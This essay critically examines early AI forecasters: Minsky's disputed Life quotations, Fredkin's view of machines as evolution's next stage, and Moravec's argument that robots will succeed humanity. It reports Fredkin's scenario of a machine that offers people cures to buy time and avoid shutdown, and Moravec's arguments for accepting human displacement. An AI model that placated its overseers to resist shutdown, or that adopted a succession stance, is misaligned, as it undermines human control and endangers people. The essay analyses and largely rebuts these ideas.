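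| Switching off would be like cutting off the food supply, and the Russians were three years behind | Plausible | A talk or letter in which Minsky used the same argument |
| Once computers had control, people might never get it back | Plausible | Other remarks by Minsky from about 1970 |
| He had warned the Pentagon again and again | Uncertain | Correspondence between MIT and ARPA |
| Machines might keep people as pets | Uncertain | A dated use of the line before November 1970 |
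| The machine would reach genius in months, then incalculable powers | Doubtful | Notes that show any condition he attached |
| Average human intelligence would arrive in three to eight years | Doubtful | Notes, or a complaint he sent to Life at the time |

The first two statements match an article published under Minsky's name in 1966. But the phrase "immense mentalities" sounds more like Darrach, who had just written of a godsend becoming a Golem, than like the plain prose of that article.

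The remark about meat is safe to cite because the idea was widely shared. McCorduck used "Meat Machines" as the title of a chapter on the growing conviction that brains are a kind of machine. The words before it, "And why not?", are harder to interpret. Darrach had asked Minsky two questions together, one about the brain and one about evolution. Minsky might have been agreeing with both, or only defending the idea that a circuit could do what a brain does. Citing the reply as proof that he welcomed machines succeeding humans relies on how Darrach arranged the conversation.

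The line about never regaining control goes slightly further than the 1966 article, where Minsky only raised the question, and it agrees with his reported answer about the off switch. That answer is the most specific reasoning in the interview, and it responds to a question any reporter would ask. Darrach paraphrased the advice to solve control first, without quotation marks, so even an accurate report of it would not preserve either man's words.

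Minsky could have told Darrach that he had warned Pentagon officials without having done so, so the quotation and the warning need separate checks. Letters between MIT and ARPA from before November 1970 would show whether he had warned them. Letters from just afterwards might show whether he stood by the quotation, since he had publicly accused the agency that paid for his laboratory of failing to understand its own programme.

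The remark about pets has the most complicated history. In *This Could Be Important* (2019), McCorduck credited Fredkin with the idea that mature AIs would find humans dull and might keep them as pets. She dated it to more than forty years earlier, which could be before or after the Life article. American Heritage attributed the opposite line to Minsky, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", but gave no source. The joke may have circulated at MIT, where several people could have made it and a visitor could have credited the wrong one. Life's version is the earliest of these three in print, so Minsky has the best claim to the remark, but the remark is weak evidence of what he seriously expected.

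The forecast as printed deserves the lowest grade, although Minsky probably did give Darrach some surprisingly short estimate. The claim that a machine would go from average intelligence to genius in months is only partly supported, since the 1966 article called the process rapid but gave no figure. The most likely error is that the quotation left out a condition, such as a breakthrough in learning or a larger budget. Without Darrach's notes this is a guess, and it should not replace the printed quotation.

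Later copies of the article have added errors. The transcription on *1967* gives the capacity of Shakey's computer as more than 1 million bits, where the printed article has 7 million, and changes Minsky's "computers" to "computer" in the line about control. Neither error changes his meaning, but the magazine is the better source for his exact words.

Complaints made in the weeks after publication would be stronger evidence than later recollections. Life's staff tallied readers' letters a year later in the *Summary of mail received about the November 19 issue of LIFE* (1971), which covers the two weeks to 3 December 1971. A similar summary for the issue of 20 November 1970, if one exists, could show whether Minsky, Raphael or anyone else at MIT or SRI wrote in. An objection from Minsky that December would be strong evidence that he was misquoted, because none of the predictions attributed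 to him had yet failed. Silence would be weaker evidence that the quotation was accurate, since he might have complained privately or thought a picture magazine not worth correcting.

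## Fredkin's view that artificial intelligence is evolution's next stage

The record of Edward Fredkin's words is more reliable than that of Minsky's, because McCorduck printed Fredkin's answers in long passages in *Machines Who Think*, while Darrach worked short remarks by Minsky into his own story. Fredkin and Minsky were friends and shared most of their fears about control. But Fredkin also saw intelligent machines as part of natural history, a new kind of life whose achievements people could hardly imagine.

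### A professor without a degree

Fredkin (1934–2023) grew up in Los Angeles, the son of Russian immigrants. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ed Fredkin* (2006), he recalled leaving the California Institute of Technology in 1954, just before it could expel him for never doing homework. He joined the Air Force and flew fighters. In 1956 it sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to help test a computerised air-defence system. The system was a year late, so he spent the year learning to program.

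Licklider, who had not yet gone to ARPA, then hired him at a consulting firm. In 1962 Fredkin founded a company that built machines for reading scientific data off film. It went public in January 1969, and Wolfram's *Programmer of the Universe* says this made Fredkin worth more than $10 million on paper. He bought a Caribbean island in 1970, when he thought a third world war might be close, and assumed the fallout would not reach it. By then MIT had made him a full professor, although he had no degree. He took over Project MAC in 1971, the year after its researchers alarmed Darrach, and ran it until 1974.

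Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who knew Fredkin for forty years, found that Fredkin had not been very central to the project's intellectual work and that some of his stories did not match the archives. Fredkin had long said that he was running a certain kind of program in 1961, and Wolfram had repeated the claim in a book. Fredkin's own papers suggest that he had not seriously tried it even by 1969. His recollections therefore need checking, but this matters less for the interview with McCorduck, where he was giving the opinions he held at the time.

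Fredkin had held some of those opinions for years. In 1963, two years before Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, he published a long survey of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer. Wolfram describes its ending as a "rousing (?)" vision of AI taking over from humans. The question mark is Wolfram's, and it suggests that although he was Fredkin's friend, he was unsure how much Fredkin welcomed the prospect.

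### The universe as a computer

Fredkin's most ambitious idea was that the universe is a computer. *Did the Universe Just Happen?* (Wright, 1988) explained it using the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together, repeatedly, by the same rule. Each cell switches on or off depending on its own state and its neighbours' states. Under one of Fredkin's favourite rules, a cell comes on if an odd number of the five cells consisting of itself and the four beside it were on a moment earlier. Five cells with two states each have 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements, and a rule must give a result for each one, so there are 2³², or about 4 billion, possible rules. Some turn a few scattered cells into intricate, shifting patterns. Fredkin believed that space is a three-dimensional grid of this sort, governed by a single rule, and that an electron is only a pattern moving across the cells.

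Most physicists thought Fredkin's idea that the universe is a computer was wrong or eccentric. Philip Morrison of MIT told students that Fredkin naturally took the universe for a computer, and that a cheese merchant would have taken it for a big cheese. Minsky and the physicist Richard Feynman admired Fredkin's originality, but Wright reported that neither was ever convinced.

Fredkin extended the theory to the mind. He told Wright that one information process runs physics, that another, encoded in DNA, controls life, and that "our thought processes are basically information processing" too. He regarded even a carbon atom as an arrangement of bits, and thought it made no difference what sort of machine held them. A universal computer, which in practice means any ordinary computer with enough time and memory, can simulate any process that somebody can describe precisely. If thinking is such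 a process, a computer can do it, and could be faster or larger than a human brain. Wright reported that Fredkin believed intelligence could be mechanised "without limit".

This conclusion about minds does not depend on the theory about the universe. Minsky called the brain a computer made of meat without believing that the universe is a computer. The theory also gives the conclusion little support. Information Philosopher's *Edward Fredkin* describes Fredkin and like-minded thinkers as extreme reductionists, who reduce biology to chemistry, chemistry to physics, and physics to computation. On this view a pond is also a computation, and the theory doesn't explain what a mind has that a pond lacks, or how long engineers would need to identify the difference.

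Part of Fredkin's theory counts against confident forecasts. He stressed that with many cellular automata there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run every step, and told Wright that even an all-powerful God would have to do so. Fredkin thought this could make human behaviour unpredictable even if it were completely determined. If he was right, the builders of a machine more complex than a person should likewise be unable to predict everything it would do.

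### Sam and George

Fredkin described the gap between such machines and people to McCorduck by imagining two machines, Sam and George. They stand next to each other to exchange information as fast as possible. A person knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about, and Sam replies, "Things in general," because it has no way to explain. Between the knock and the end of the question, Sam has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said.

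Taken literally, the comparison is far-fetched. If 100 billion people have ever lived, and each spoke 10,000 words a day for 30 years, together they spoke about 11 billion billion words. Sam would have perhaps three seconds to say as much. Even a billionth as many words in that time would make Fredkin's point, since no person could follow the conversation.

Fredkin concluded that machines and people would hardly communicate unless the machines "condescend to talk to us" about something that interested people. But speed alone would not keep the machines from talking to people. A machine as fast as Sam could explain itself to a human visitor all afternoon while using a tiny fraction of its capacity. It would stay silent only if it did not care to talk or if its thoughts could not be translated into human terms. Fredkin's story assumes both, but neither follows from the machines' speed.

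McCorduck listened to Fredkin sympathetically. In her 2019 memoir, she recalled that she began as a friendly sceptic about AI and slowly came to believe it was inevitable, part of a wish to push beyond human limits that went back at least to the Scientific Revolution. She compared Fredkin's idea that mature AIs would find people dull with Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which the machines get bored and leave rather than rebel or conquer anyone, and the people miss them.

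### Whether machines could remain servants

Fredkin was less relaxed about it in 1979. He told McCorduck that machines with "independent goals" would eventually exist whatever people did, and that it would be very hard to keep a machine "a million times smarter than you as your slave". But in the same answer he said that there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this, and that he did not know.

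The remark about slavery is persuasive if the machine wants something else and its owner has to hold it back, but less so if the machine wants to help. Parents serve infants far less intelligent than themselves without being forced. Good had proposed giving machines the aim of helping from the start, and Fredkin did not explain why this must fail. His phrase "independent goals" covers anything from a machine that picks its own goals to one that pursues a goal its builders specified badly, and these require different precautions.

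He also expected there to be very little time to correct mistakes. Once machines started to get smart, he said, they would cover in "a matter of hours" what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. Minsky's machine in Life needed months to reach genius. Fredkin offered no calculation for his figure, which ignores the time machines would need to learn from experiments or from building factories. Minsky had worried about a rival government, but Fredkin thought that if the breakthrough came at Stanford, the danger was that the "Stanford AI Lab might" take over the world, rather than the United States, because a few dozen academics could get ahead of their own government.

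Fredkin added another reason to Minsky's and Good's for not relying on the off switch. He suggested that the machine could make itself welcome by tossing people "a few tidbits", such as a cure for some disease, whatever its real motives were. People would then have trouble telling a friendly machine from one that was buying time, since both would hand over the cure. This is a better argument than any Darrach heard from people at MIT, because it doesn't require people to have already handed over the economy or the nuclear defences. It does require a machine that can plan far ahead and wants to stay on.

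### What could be done beforehand

Fredkin thought a ban was hopeless because computer hardware was becoming so cheap. He said he could now buy a machine for five dollars that was better than one costing five million dollars twenty years earlier, which means the price had halved about once a year. If this went on, a newspaper boy could soon save enough in a month to buy a computer fit for AI research. Some "mad genius", or even a child, might then build on published research and finish the work in private. Fredkin thought that nobody could license computers, and that only a sudden worldwide death penalty for using electricity might prevent this. He therefore dismissed the restraint Weizenbaum wanted as an attempt to stop time.

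Fredkin's argument depends on hardware being the main thing a lone inventor lacked. A cheap computer would not supply the missing ideas, and in the 1970s the ideas were less developed than the machines. Shakey's team had a powerful computer by 1970 and still had to paint the edges of the blocks. Fredkin partly allowed for this by imagining "some Newton-like person", but someone that rare is a weaker reason to give up on control than a generation of newspaper boys would be.

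His own record also shows that large projects can be stopped. He told the Computer History Museum that while running Project MAC he had argued, in a debate at IBM's headquarters, that the company should drop a vast secret programme called Future Systems, and that IBM cancelled it two weeks later. He also claimed to have ended a Soviet-bloc effort, employing 140,000 people, to copy IBM's System/360 computers. Fredkin could have replied that both projects had managers who could cancel them, and that he had opposed them because he thought they would fail. He feared that AI would succeed and soon need no managers.

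With a ban ruled out, Fredkin recommended continuing the research in a way that "promises to be best for all of society", but he did not believe good intentions would be enough. When John McCarthy suggested asking an artificial intelligence what to do, Fredkin objected that this presumed "the good guys have it first". He imagined a mad scientist working in the mountains of Ecuador, whom only another artificial intelligence could detect. He argued that society needed ways to protect itself, and that these were "the very same things we're protecting ourselves against".

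That plan is hard to reconcile with his own view of control. A machine clever enough to find and stop a hidden rival might be just as hard to control. The plan makes most sense for an early period, when the machine is good at detecting rivals but still too limited to escape its owners. Even then, the owners have to stay ahead of every secret competitor, so they have a reason to hurry and little time to be careful.

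Fredkin proposed no treaty or inspection system in these answers, although the problem he described was international. The oral history contains no plan for controlling AI either, but that is weak evidence that he had none, since the interview dealt mainly with his early career and ended before he had told most of his Russian stories. One story he did tell bears on his warning that the Russians were working on AI "like crazy". He said he had discovered that the Soviet bloc could build its copies of IBM machines only in very small numbers, and had persuaded Moscow to buy computers instead. He gave no date, but if he already knew this when he talked to McCorduck, he had good reason to doubt that the Russians would develop AI first.

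Fredkin also proposed that people start worrying early, and he complained that he could not persuade "anyone else in the field" to do so. Colleagues got annoyed. Some said that he was right but that mentioning it would be a disservice to the world. Others advised him to wait until intelligent machines were more obviously on the way, which he thought would be too late. McCorduck's chapter shows that he exaggerated his isolation. She later quoted Minsky as saying that "a certain number of people" ought to worry about whether AI would turn out to be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. Minsky argued that someone had to prepare even for a disaster decades away.

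### The third great event

In the BBC clip *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI* (March 1982), which seems to come from the science series *Horizon*, Fredkin named three great events in the history of the universe. The first was its creation, "obviously the biggest and most important event". The second was the appearance of life, which he called an almost magical organising principle. The third was the appearance of artificial intelligence, which he thought "equal in importance".

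Fredkin did not make clear which event he thought AI equaled. If the creation of the universe is the biggest event, nothing else can match it, so he most likely meant the appearance of life. That would still place AI above everything that happened between the first cell and the computer, including human evolution. He justified this ranking by calling AI "a kind-of life that's very different", with possibilities for intellectual achievement that are "hard for us to imagine".

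Fredkin's theory of information helps explain why he ranked the appearance of AI with the origin of life. If life began when matter started to carry instructions in DNA, then the appearance of a being that runs on instructions in a computer is a similar beginning. Fredkin spoke of AI's appearance as a historical event, but the programs of 1982 had none of the powers that would justify this rank, so he was ranking something he expected. An event can also be important without being good, as it would be if an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth.

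### From evolution to succession

Fredkin's remarks, and the use that others made of such ideas, suggest an argument with four premises and two conclusions:

1. Thinking is information processing, and a computer can do it.
2. Computers will go on improving until they think far better than people.
3. Evolution produces new forms of life that outdo the old ones, and intelligent machines are the next such form.
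4. Nobody can hold this back for long, because the means will be cheap and widespread.
5. Machines will therefore succeed people as the leading intelligence on Earth.
6. This succession is natural, so people should accept it or even welcome it.

Fredkin said most of what leads up to the fifth line, but he was less certain than he appears in the list, because he thought machines with independent goals might be avoidable. He did not assert the sixth to McCorduck or the BBC. He told McCorduck that he wanted to make the future "more secure for human beings", which fits poorly with the view that they should step aside. Others were bolder. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* describes Moravec as suggesting that humans' whole purpose is to be an interim stage that builds its successor.

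The third premise misdescribes evolution, which has no fixed sequence of stages and therefore no next one. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself in a given place, and lineages branch far more often than one replaces another. Bacteria, for example, still exist in vast numbers alongside animals. The great majority of species that ever lived are extinct, and most left no descendants more intelligent than themselves. Machines that engineers design are also not products of natural selection in the ordinary sense. They could become so if they copied themselves with variations, but selection would then favour the machines that copied themselves most successfully, which might not be the most intelligent.

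A looser version of the premise is true. Evolution made people and people make machines, so machines are a product of nature too. But a worldwide ban on AI, or a decision to smash every computer, would also be the work of evolved brains. If everything people do is natural, calling something natural gives no reason to choose it over anything else.

The step to the last line also faces a problem that David Hume identified in the eighteenth century, which is that statements about what is the case do not by themselves yield a statement about what ought to be. Smallpox was a product of evolution, and people were right to eradicate it. Fredkin told Wright that the universe was probably the consequence of "something I would call intelligent" and was running to answer some question. Even if better computers would serve that purpose, someone else's purpose in starting the universe does not automatically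 bind the people who live in it. Wright joked that they might exist to help a remote hacker work out the digits of pi, and few people would give up their lives for that.

The best reply to Hume's objection is to state the missing value openly. Suppose that knowledge and intellectual achievement matter most, whoever attains them. The history of life is then needed only to show that machines will attain more than people, and the recommendation follows from the value. Fredkin's words about unimaginable achievement suggest this value, and Quillian's loyalty to intelligence in any medium expresses it more bluntly. Adding the value makes the argument valid, but whether the value is right remains in dispute. Good would have answered that achievement is worth nothing if nobody is conscious to enjoy it. Even someone who prizes achievement above everything else could want machines to exist alongside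 people, since the value doesn't require people to disappear unless they obstruct that achievement.

Defenders of succession dismissed revulsion at the idea as "species chauvinism", according to the Los Angeles Times. The charge has some merit, because evolution would have given people a bias towards their own kind whether or not their kind deserved it. But evolution also gave them curiosity and an admiration for cleverness, so anyone who discounts the bias because of its origin should discount these too. People can also object to losing their own lives or their children's without thinking that humans are better than machines.

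Fredkin was closer to a different defence, which doesn't claim that succession is good. If nobody can prevent it, nobody has a duty to, and people should spend their effort on what sort of machines arrive and how those machines treat the people already here. This argument legitimately uses a fact to rule out an option, rather than to derive a value. It therefore depends on whether succession really is unpreventable, and Fredkin's evidence for that was the falling price of computers and his conviction that someone would go ahead. Even if he was right about both, a delay of fifty years would have mattered a great deal to the people alive in 1979.

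## Moravec's argument that robots will succeed humanity

Hans Moravec, at Stanford, calculated how much computing a mind requires and used the figure to predict when machines would reach human equivalence. Fredkin, who thought nobody could hold AI back because computers were getting so cheap, gave no such figure. Moravec argued that machines would then displace people through ordinary economic competition. In his account, this could happen without a runaway defence computer, and even if the machines were entirely friendly.

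### How the essays developed

Moravec's interest in hardware grew out of frustration with his robot, the Stanford Cart. Mechanical engineers had built the Cart, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, in the early 1960s to study how people on Earth might steer a lunar rover. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, called it the "poor relation" of the laboratory's Hand-Eye project. He wanted the Cart to drive itself around obstacles, but his programs took several minutes to process each picture. He often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change to the program had helped, so a single trial took hours.

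In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), Moravec recalled first writing up his estimate in 1974. The essay that sets it out in full, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), is dated 12 May 1976. His list of *PUBLICATIONS* dates it a year earlier, but the text cites magazine articles from 1976. The essay is a plea to colleagues for bigger machines and has no section on humanity's future. In its last section, "Bombast", Moravec complained that the field's leaders wanted to discover laws of intelligence, as physicists would, when the real problem was engineering and scale. He also complained that researchers had kept quiet about their feeble computers because they feared for their funding.

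Moravec devotes the last section of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) to his argument that robots will succeed humanity. The paper's heading gives two dates, 21 July 1976 and 1978, and the text mentions a chess tournament of March 1977, so it is unclear how much he had written by the first date. He had written the argument by 3 September 1977, when he merged this essay with another into *INTELLIGENT MACHINES* (Moravec, 1977), which has almost identical pages on the future. The science fiction magazine Analog printed *Today's Computers* in February 1979. A companion piece, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), appeared in an anthology in 1982. It gives later dates for his predictions and adds a political argument against stopping the development of intelligent machines.

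### The estimate from the eye

Moravec began with vision because physiologists had worked out what the first layers of the eye do. Neurons in the retina combine signals from neighbouring points to pick out edges, curves and movement. A program can do something similar to a digital picture, for example by subtracting from each point the average brightness around it. Moravec assumed that the rest of the visual system works as hard for its size as the retina, and used three figures:

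- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so each operation covers a picture of a million points, or pixels.
- The visual cortex is about a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so each picture goes through the equivalent of a thousand operations.
- The eye can process about ten pictures a second.

The visual system therefore performs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 million-pixel operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least ten seconds to perform one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points. At ten seconds, a million-pixel picture would have taken 160 seconds, making the visual system 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times as fast. Moravec cut this ratio to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He called the reduction an order of magnitude, although it is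 a factor of 16.

John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he called for an allowance larger than 16 and then used the figures to challenge Moravec's argument. If seeing takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 should completely process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would need 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. McCarthy concluded that if vision lacked only computing power, Moravec ought to be able to demonstrate it.

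A slow computer explains why a robot cannot see in real time, but not why nobody had a program that could interpret one photograph overnight. Moravec could have answered that programmers find good programs by trying many bad ones, which they cannot do when each trial takes two days. He could also have pointed to memory, since the PDP-10 held 9.4 million bits and a single million-pixel picture at eight bits a pixel would have nearly filled it.

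The Cart provided evidence for both men's views. According to *Stanford Cart in 1979*, it slowly negotiated obstacle courses that year by tracking a few dozen corners of objects, while a mainframe computer steered it by radio. McCarthy (1980) praised this work in a letter, crediting Moravec as the first to reach an almost 20-year-old goal in surroundings that included ordinary objects. Careful programming had achieved this without the millionfold increase, but the robot was still far slower than a human.

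In his 1978 essay, Moravec calculated the same 100,000-fold gap differently and made an arithmetic error. He no longer mentioned the allowance for skipped operations. He converted 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour instead of 36 million, then compared the 3 million with a computer's 30 an hour. The correct conversion would have given a 1.2-million-fold gap.

### The estimate from information theory

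Moravec checked his result with a calculation for the whole brain. He reasoned that things that compute a great deal change in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a stationary rock is predictable and computes almost nothing. He therefore measured a machine's power by how many different states it could move to next:

compute power = log₂ N / t

N is the number of equally likely next states and t is the time one change takes, so the result is in bits per second.

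A PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions in a microsecond, using one of 2⁴ special registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, often because their order does not matter, so Moravec reduced the figure to 8.5 million. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to switch a thousand times a second. That gives 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states and a compute power of 40 trillion bits per second. This is about 4.7 million times the PDP-10's figure, a ratio Moravec described as "about a million".

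The visual cortex is roughly a tenth of the brain, so the estimated gaps of 100,000 for vision and a million for the whole brain are consistent. They support each other less than they appear to, because Moravec rated the brain by its individual neurons and the computer by its instructions. He also noted that a PDP-10 rated by its 100,000 switching devices, each able to change in 100 billionths of a second, would have a power of a trillion bits per second. The brain would then be ahead by a factor of only 40. Moravec counted instructions because rewiring a computer for every new task would take far too long, so the factor of a million partly reflects how convenient computers are to program.

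The formula also measures the variety of behaviour but not its usefulness. A machine that tossed 40 billion coins a thousand times a second would get the same score as a human brain. A sperm whale scores higher than a person on Moravec's chart. A later chart derived from it put a chimpanzee, a human and a Dell computer on one graph, and a critic in Communications of the ACM objected that this does not make their abilities comparable.

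Moravec's estimate also assumes that neurons are simple switches, wired about as efficiently as possible, and that no important computation happens in their chemistry. If each of a neuron's thousands of connections did as much computing as he attributed to the whole cell, the estimate would be thousands of times too low. The number of neurons is also uncertain, since elsewhere in the same essay Moravec puts it at a hundred billion for animals of near-human intelligence.

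### Why ten years

Moravec plotted the price of a transistor from about $100 in the early 1950s to a fraction of a cent in the mid-1970s and found that, allowing for gains in speed and reliability, it had fallen tenfold every five years. If that continued, underestimating the computing power required by a factor of a thousand would make the predicted date only 15 years too early.

Moravec expected computer prices to fall faster for a while because computers were about to enter stoves, cars and washing machines. He thought this mass market would cut the cost of computing a hundredfold in five years, as had happened with pocket calculators, and that another tenfold drop would follow in the next five. In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. After a thousandfold fall, the same power would cost a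 million dollars, and human equivalence would be "within reach" by about 1986. Without the extra drop from the mass market, the price after ten years would have been ten million dollars.

To let a million computers work together, Moravec adapted a sorting network by the engineer K. E. Batcher, in which every processor sends messages marked with an address and a priority. The network sorts the messages, delivers the most urgent one to each processor and returns a failure notice to the other senders. The circuitry needed per processor grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors, so going from a thousand to a million quadruples it. To stop a program that got out of control, Moravec suggested a special class of message that could reset any processor and that ordinary programs could not send. He did not return to this idea when he discussed machines that redesign themselves.

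The 1978 essay puts a ten-million-dollar machine at the start of the 21st century. The date is later mainly because Moravec changed his assumptions about prices, rather than his estimate for the brain. He now priced the machine as 10,000 existing supercomputers at ten million dollars each, or a hundred billion in total, although in 1976 he had called large computers a much worse buy than small ones. He also stopped assuming an extra fall in prices and used only the usual tenfold drop every five years. He revised the dates again in later decades.

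### Whether speed was the missing ingredient

Hardware could provide human equivalence only if somebody wrote the right programs. In *Today's Computers*, Moravec assumed that software would keep pace because big computers help people program. His two main reasons for optimism were the history of flight and the history of animals.

Moravec wrote that flight without enough engine power is "heartbreakingly difficult", but that with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers understood lift and turbulence best after they had some poor aeroplanes to experiment with. He argued that AI researchers were likewise wasting effort on ingenious shortcuts, when faster machines would let them test crude methods and improve them. Chess gave his argument some support in 1977, when a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open. Moravec attributed much of its success to its computer, which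 was at least ten times as fast as those that earlier programs had used.

Moravec thought intelligence could not depend on a string of improbable accidents, because it had evolved more than once in animals. Octopuses and squid diverged from the ancestors of humans about a billion years ago, before brains existed. Yet an octopus in a Jacques Cousteau film works out how to uncork a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. Birds and mammals developed similar learning abilities in different parts of the brain. Moravec reasoned that if blind evolution could produce intelligence several times, engineers should be able to do it in less time.

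This shows that moderate intelligence is not a fluke, but the species on Moravec's list fall well short of his goal. He admitted that only humans have produced a technological culture. McCarthy also noted that most of the two billion years of evolution was apparently spent on the lower levels of life. That could mean the step to intelligence was short, or that it was hard to begin.

McCarthy shared Moravec's "general optimism" but called his claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. He also thought existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. Moravec recalled that this was the orthodox view at the time, and that McCarthy joked that the missing breakthroughs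 would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Colleagues found Moravec's estimate horribly pessimistic, since the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about a million instructions a second for years and the estimate implied that these machines were hopeless.

Neither man had strong evidence that his missing ingredient was the only one. In a later exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Robin Hanson objected that researchers in many branches of AI blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge a program must contain. If they were right, ability would not necessarily increase with processing speed. Moravec replied that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them". Still, in *ripples and puddles* (Moravec, 2000), he allowed that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes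 of data every second.

### Cheap copies and the race into space

Moravec's argument for succession begins by supposing that human-equivalent machines would appear within ten years and would cost no more than a pocket calculator 15 years after that. Even if they were no cleverer than people, he argued, they would cost far less to produce and maintain, so an owner could put more of them to work for the same money. They could specialise completely in one job, would never tire, and could work on the sea floor or in space, where keeping people alive is very expensive. His 1978 essay adds that the Apollo programme had spent forty billion dollars to put people on the Moon, while Viking landed machines on Mars for one billion.

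Moravec attached most importance to the machines' work as programmers and engineers. They could improve their own hardware and software, making each generation smarter and cheaper than the last. Many cheap minds specialising in engineering might achieve this even though the single average mind in Minsky's forecast could not. Moravec saw no reason why progress should stop at the human level, and concluded that people would be "outclassed" however benevolent the machines were.

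Moravec held that evolutionary pressure acts on societies just as it does on organisms, and that the societies able to expand fastest will eventually dominate. He expected people to settle in space, in the large artificial habitats proposed by the physicist Gerard O'Neill, but he thought machines would soon make such colonies uneconomic. A machine, he argued, could "live in free space and love it", and robot-built factories made of lunar material would multiply faster than human towns, which needed air, gravity and decoration.

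Moravec expected the first societies in space to include both humans and machines. As the machines improved, the humans would increasingly become a "parasitic drag", and communities with fewer people per machine would outgrow the rest. Eventually the ratio of people to machines would approach zero, and "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe".

### Whether competition forces the outcome

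The ratio of people to machines can approach zero even as the number of people rises. If the number of machines doubles every year and the number of people doubles every thirty years, after thirty years there are twice as many people, but the ratio has fallen by a factor of more than 500 million. Moravec acknowledged this in 1978, when he wrote that "Humans will not necessarily become fewer" and left out the phrase about parasites. His corrected claim is about people's share of activity and leaves open whether they would die out.

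Competition would push people out altogether only if supporting them permanently slowed a society's growth. Suppose a society's resources start at R₀ and grow at a rate g, and its people use up a fixed amount c each year. After t years it has (R₀ − c/g)eᵍᵗ + c/g, while a rival without people has R₀eᵍᵗ. In the long run, the society with people is 1 − c/(gR₀) times as large as its rival. If its people consume one per cent of the initial growth, it ends up one per cent smaller and falls no further behind. The result is similar if the population grows, provided it grows more slowly than the machines. Supporting people takes a shrinking share of the economy as it expands, so competitors have little reason to get rid of them.

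Keeping people in charge would be a more serious handicap. If waiting for human approval stretched a society's doubling time from 12 months to 13, after fifty years it would be about fourteen times smaller than a rival that did not wait, and the gap would keep widening. Moravec's argument therefore gives a much stronger reason to expect people to give up authority than to expect them to disappear. It supports succession in the sense that machines would become the leading intelligence, but people could survive as dependants.

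Human survival would then depend on how the machines treated people. Moravec called intelligent machines "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche", and two species that need the same resources may come into conflict when they can no longer expand, though space offers a great deal of room before then. A machine society might eventually take the Earth's materials by decision or by force, but neither follows from Moravec's economic argument. Even the human loss of authority assumes that nobody can restrain the race to expand. A society that pulled far enough ahead could forbid its rivals to expand, or could grow more slowly than it was able to without being overtaken.

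### Moravec's reasons for not resisting

In 1978 Moravec asked why any sane human would not try to delay intelligent machines for as long as possible. His political answer was that if the United States alone halted technological development, it would succumb to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind the decision would no longer matter. Cade had argued in 1966 that governments would have to accept mechanical ministers for much the same reason.

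The only alternative Moravec considered was that the whole human race might give up progress, by "some evil and unlikely miracle". There are many possibilities in between. Governments could agree to limit a few kinds of machine and keep developing everything else, or could use machines that stay below human ability. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed, in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, not to claim territory on the Moon or put nuclear weapons in orbit. But neither could yet have gained much by colonising the Moon, so the treaty is weak evidence that they would give up a large advantage.

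Moravec also argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid, an exploding Sun or invaders from the stars would eventually destroy a society that stopped growing, and that a bigger and more diverse civilisation could cope better. Astronomers do not expect the Sun to explode, but his argument does not depend on it. By growing fast enough, he wrote, a civilisation has "a finite chance of surviving forever". This is mathematically sound. A constant ten per cent risk of destruction in each century makes eventual destruction certain, but if the risk starts at ten per cent and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 per cent.

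This is a good reason for a civilisation to spread out and become more capable, but a poor reason to hurry. Moravec noted that bigger disasters are rarer, so delaying intelligent machines by a few decades to make them safer for people would add little risk from such disasters. The policy could also let people die out while their civilisation survives.

### Whether a surviving culture is a consolation

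Moravec thought that human extinction "may not be as bad as it sounds". He argued that people will die anyway and can hope for immortality only through their children and their culture, so they should be glad to see that culture become as capable as possible. He thought the machines could take along everything people consider important, including the information in human minds and genes, and could rebuild a human community if the occasion arose.

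The first step conflates a person's own death with the end of humanity. Someone can accept dying at eighty and still be horrified that nobody will be born afterwards. Many people find their own deaths easier to bear because other people will go on living. Moravec mentioned children alongside culture as a form of immortality, but in his conclusion the culture survives and machines take the place of the children.

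Moravec might have replied that the machines are children too, since he called them the "progeny of our minds". Parents accept children who surpass them and live in ways they do not understand. This reply is somewhat persuasive if people choose smaller families over many generations, live comfortably and regard the machines as their heirs. It is much less persuasive if people disappear because they could not compete. It also requires machines that can enjoy or care about something; otherwise the universe would be Good's zombie world. Moravec assumed without argument that the machines would have feelings.

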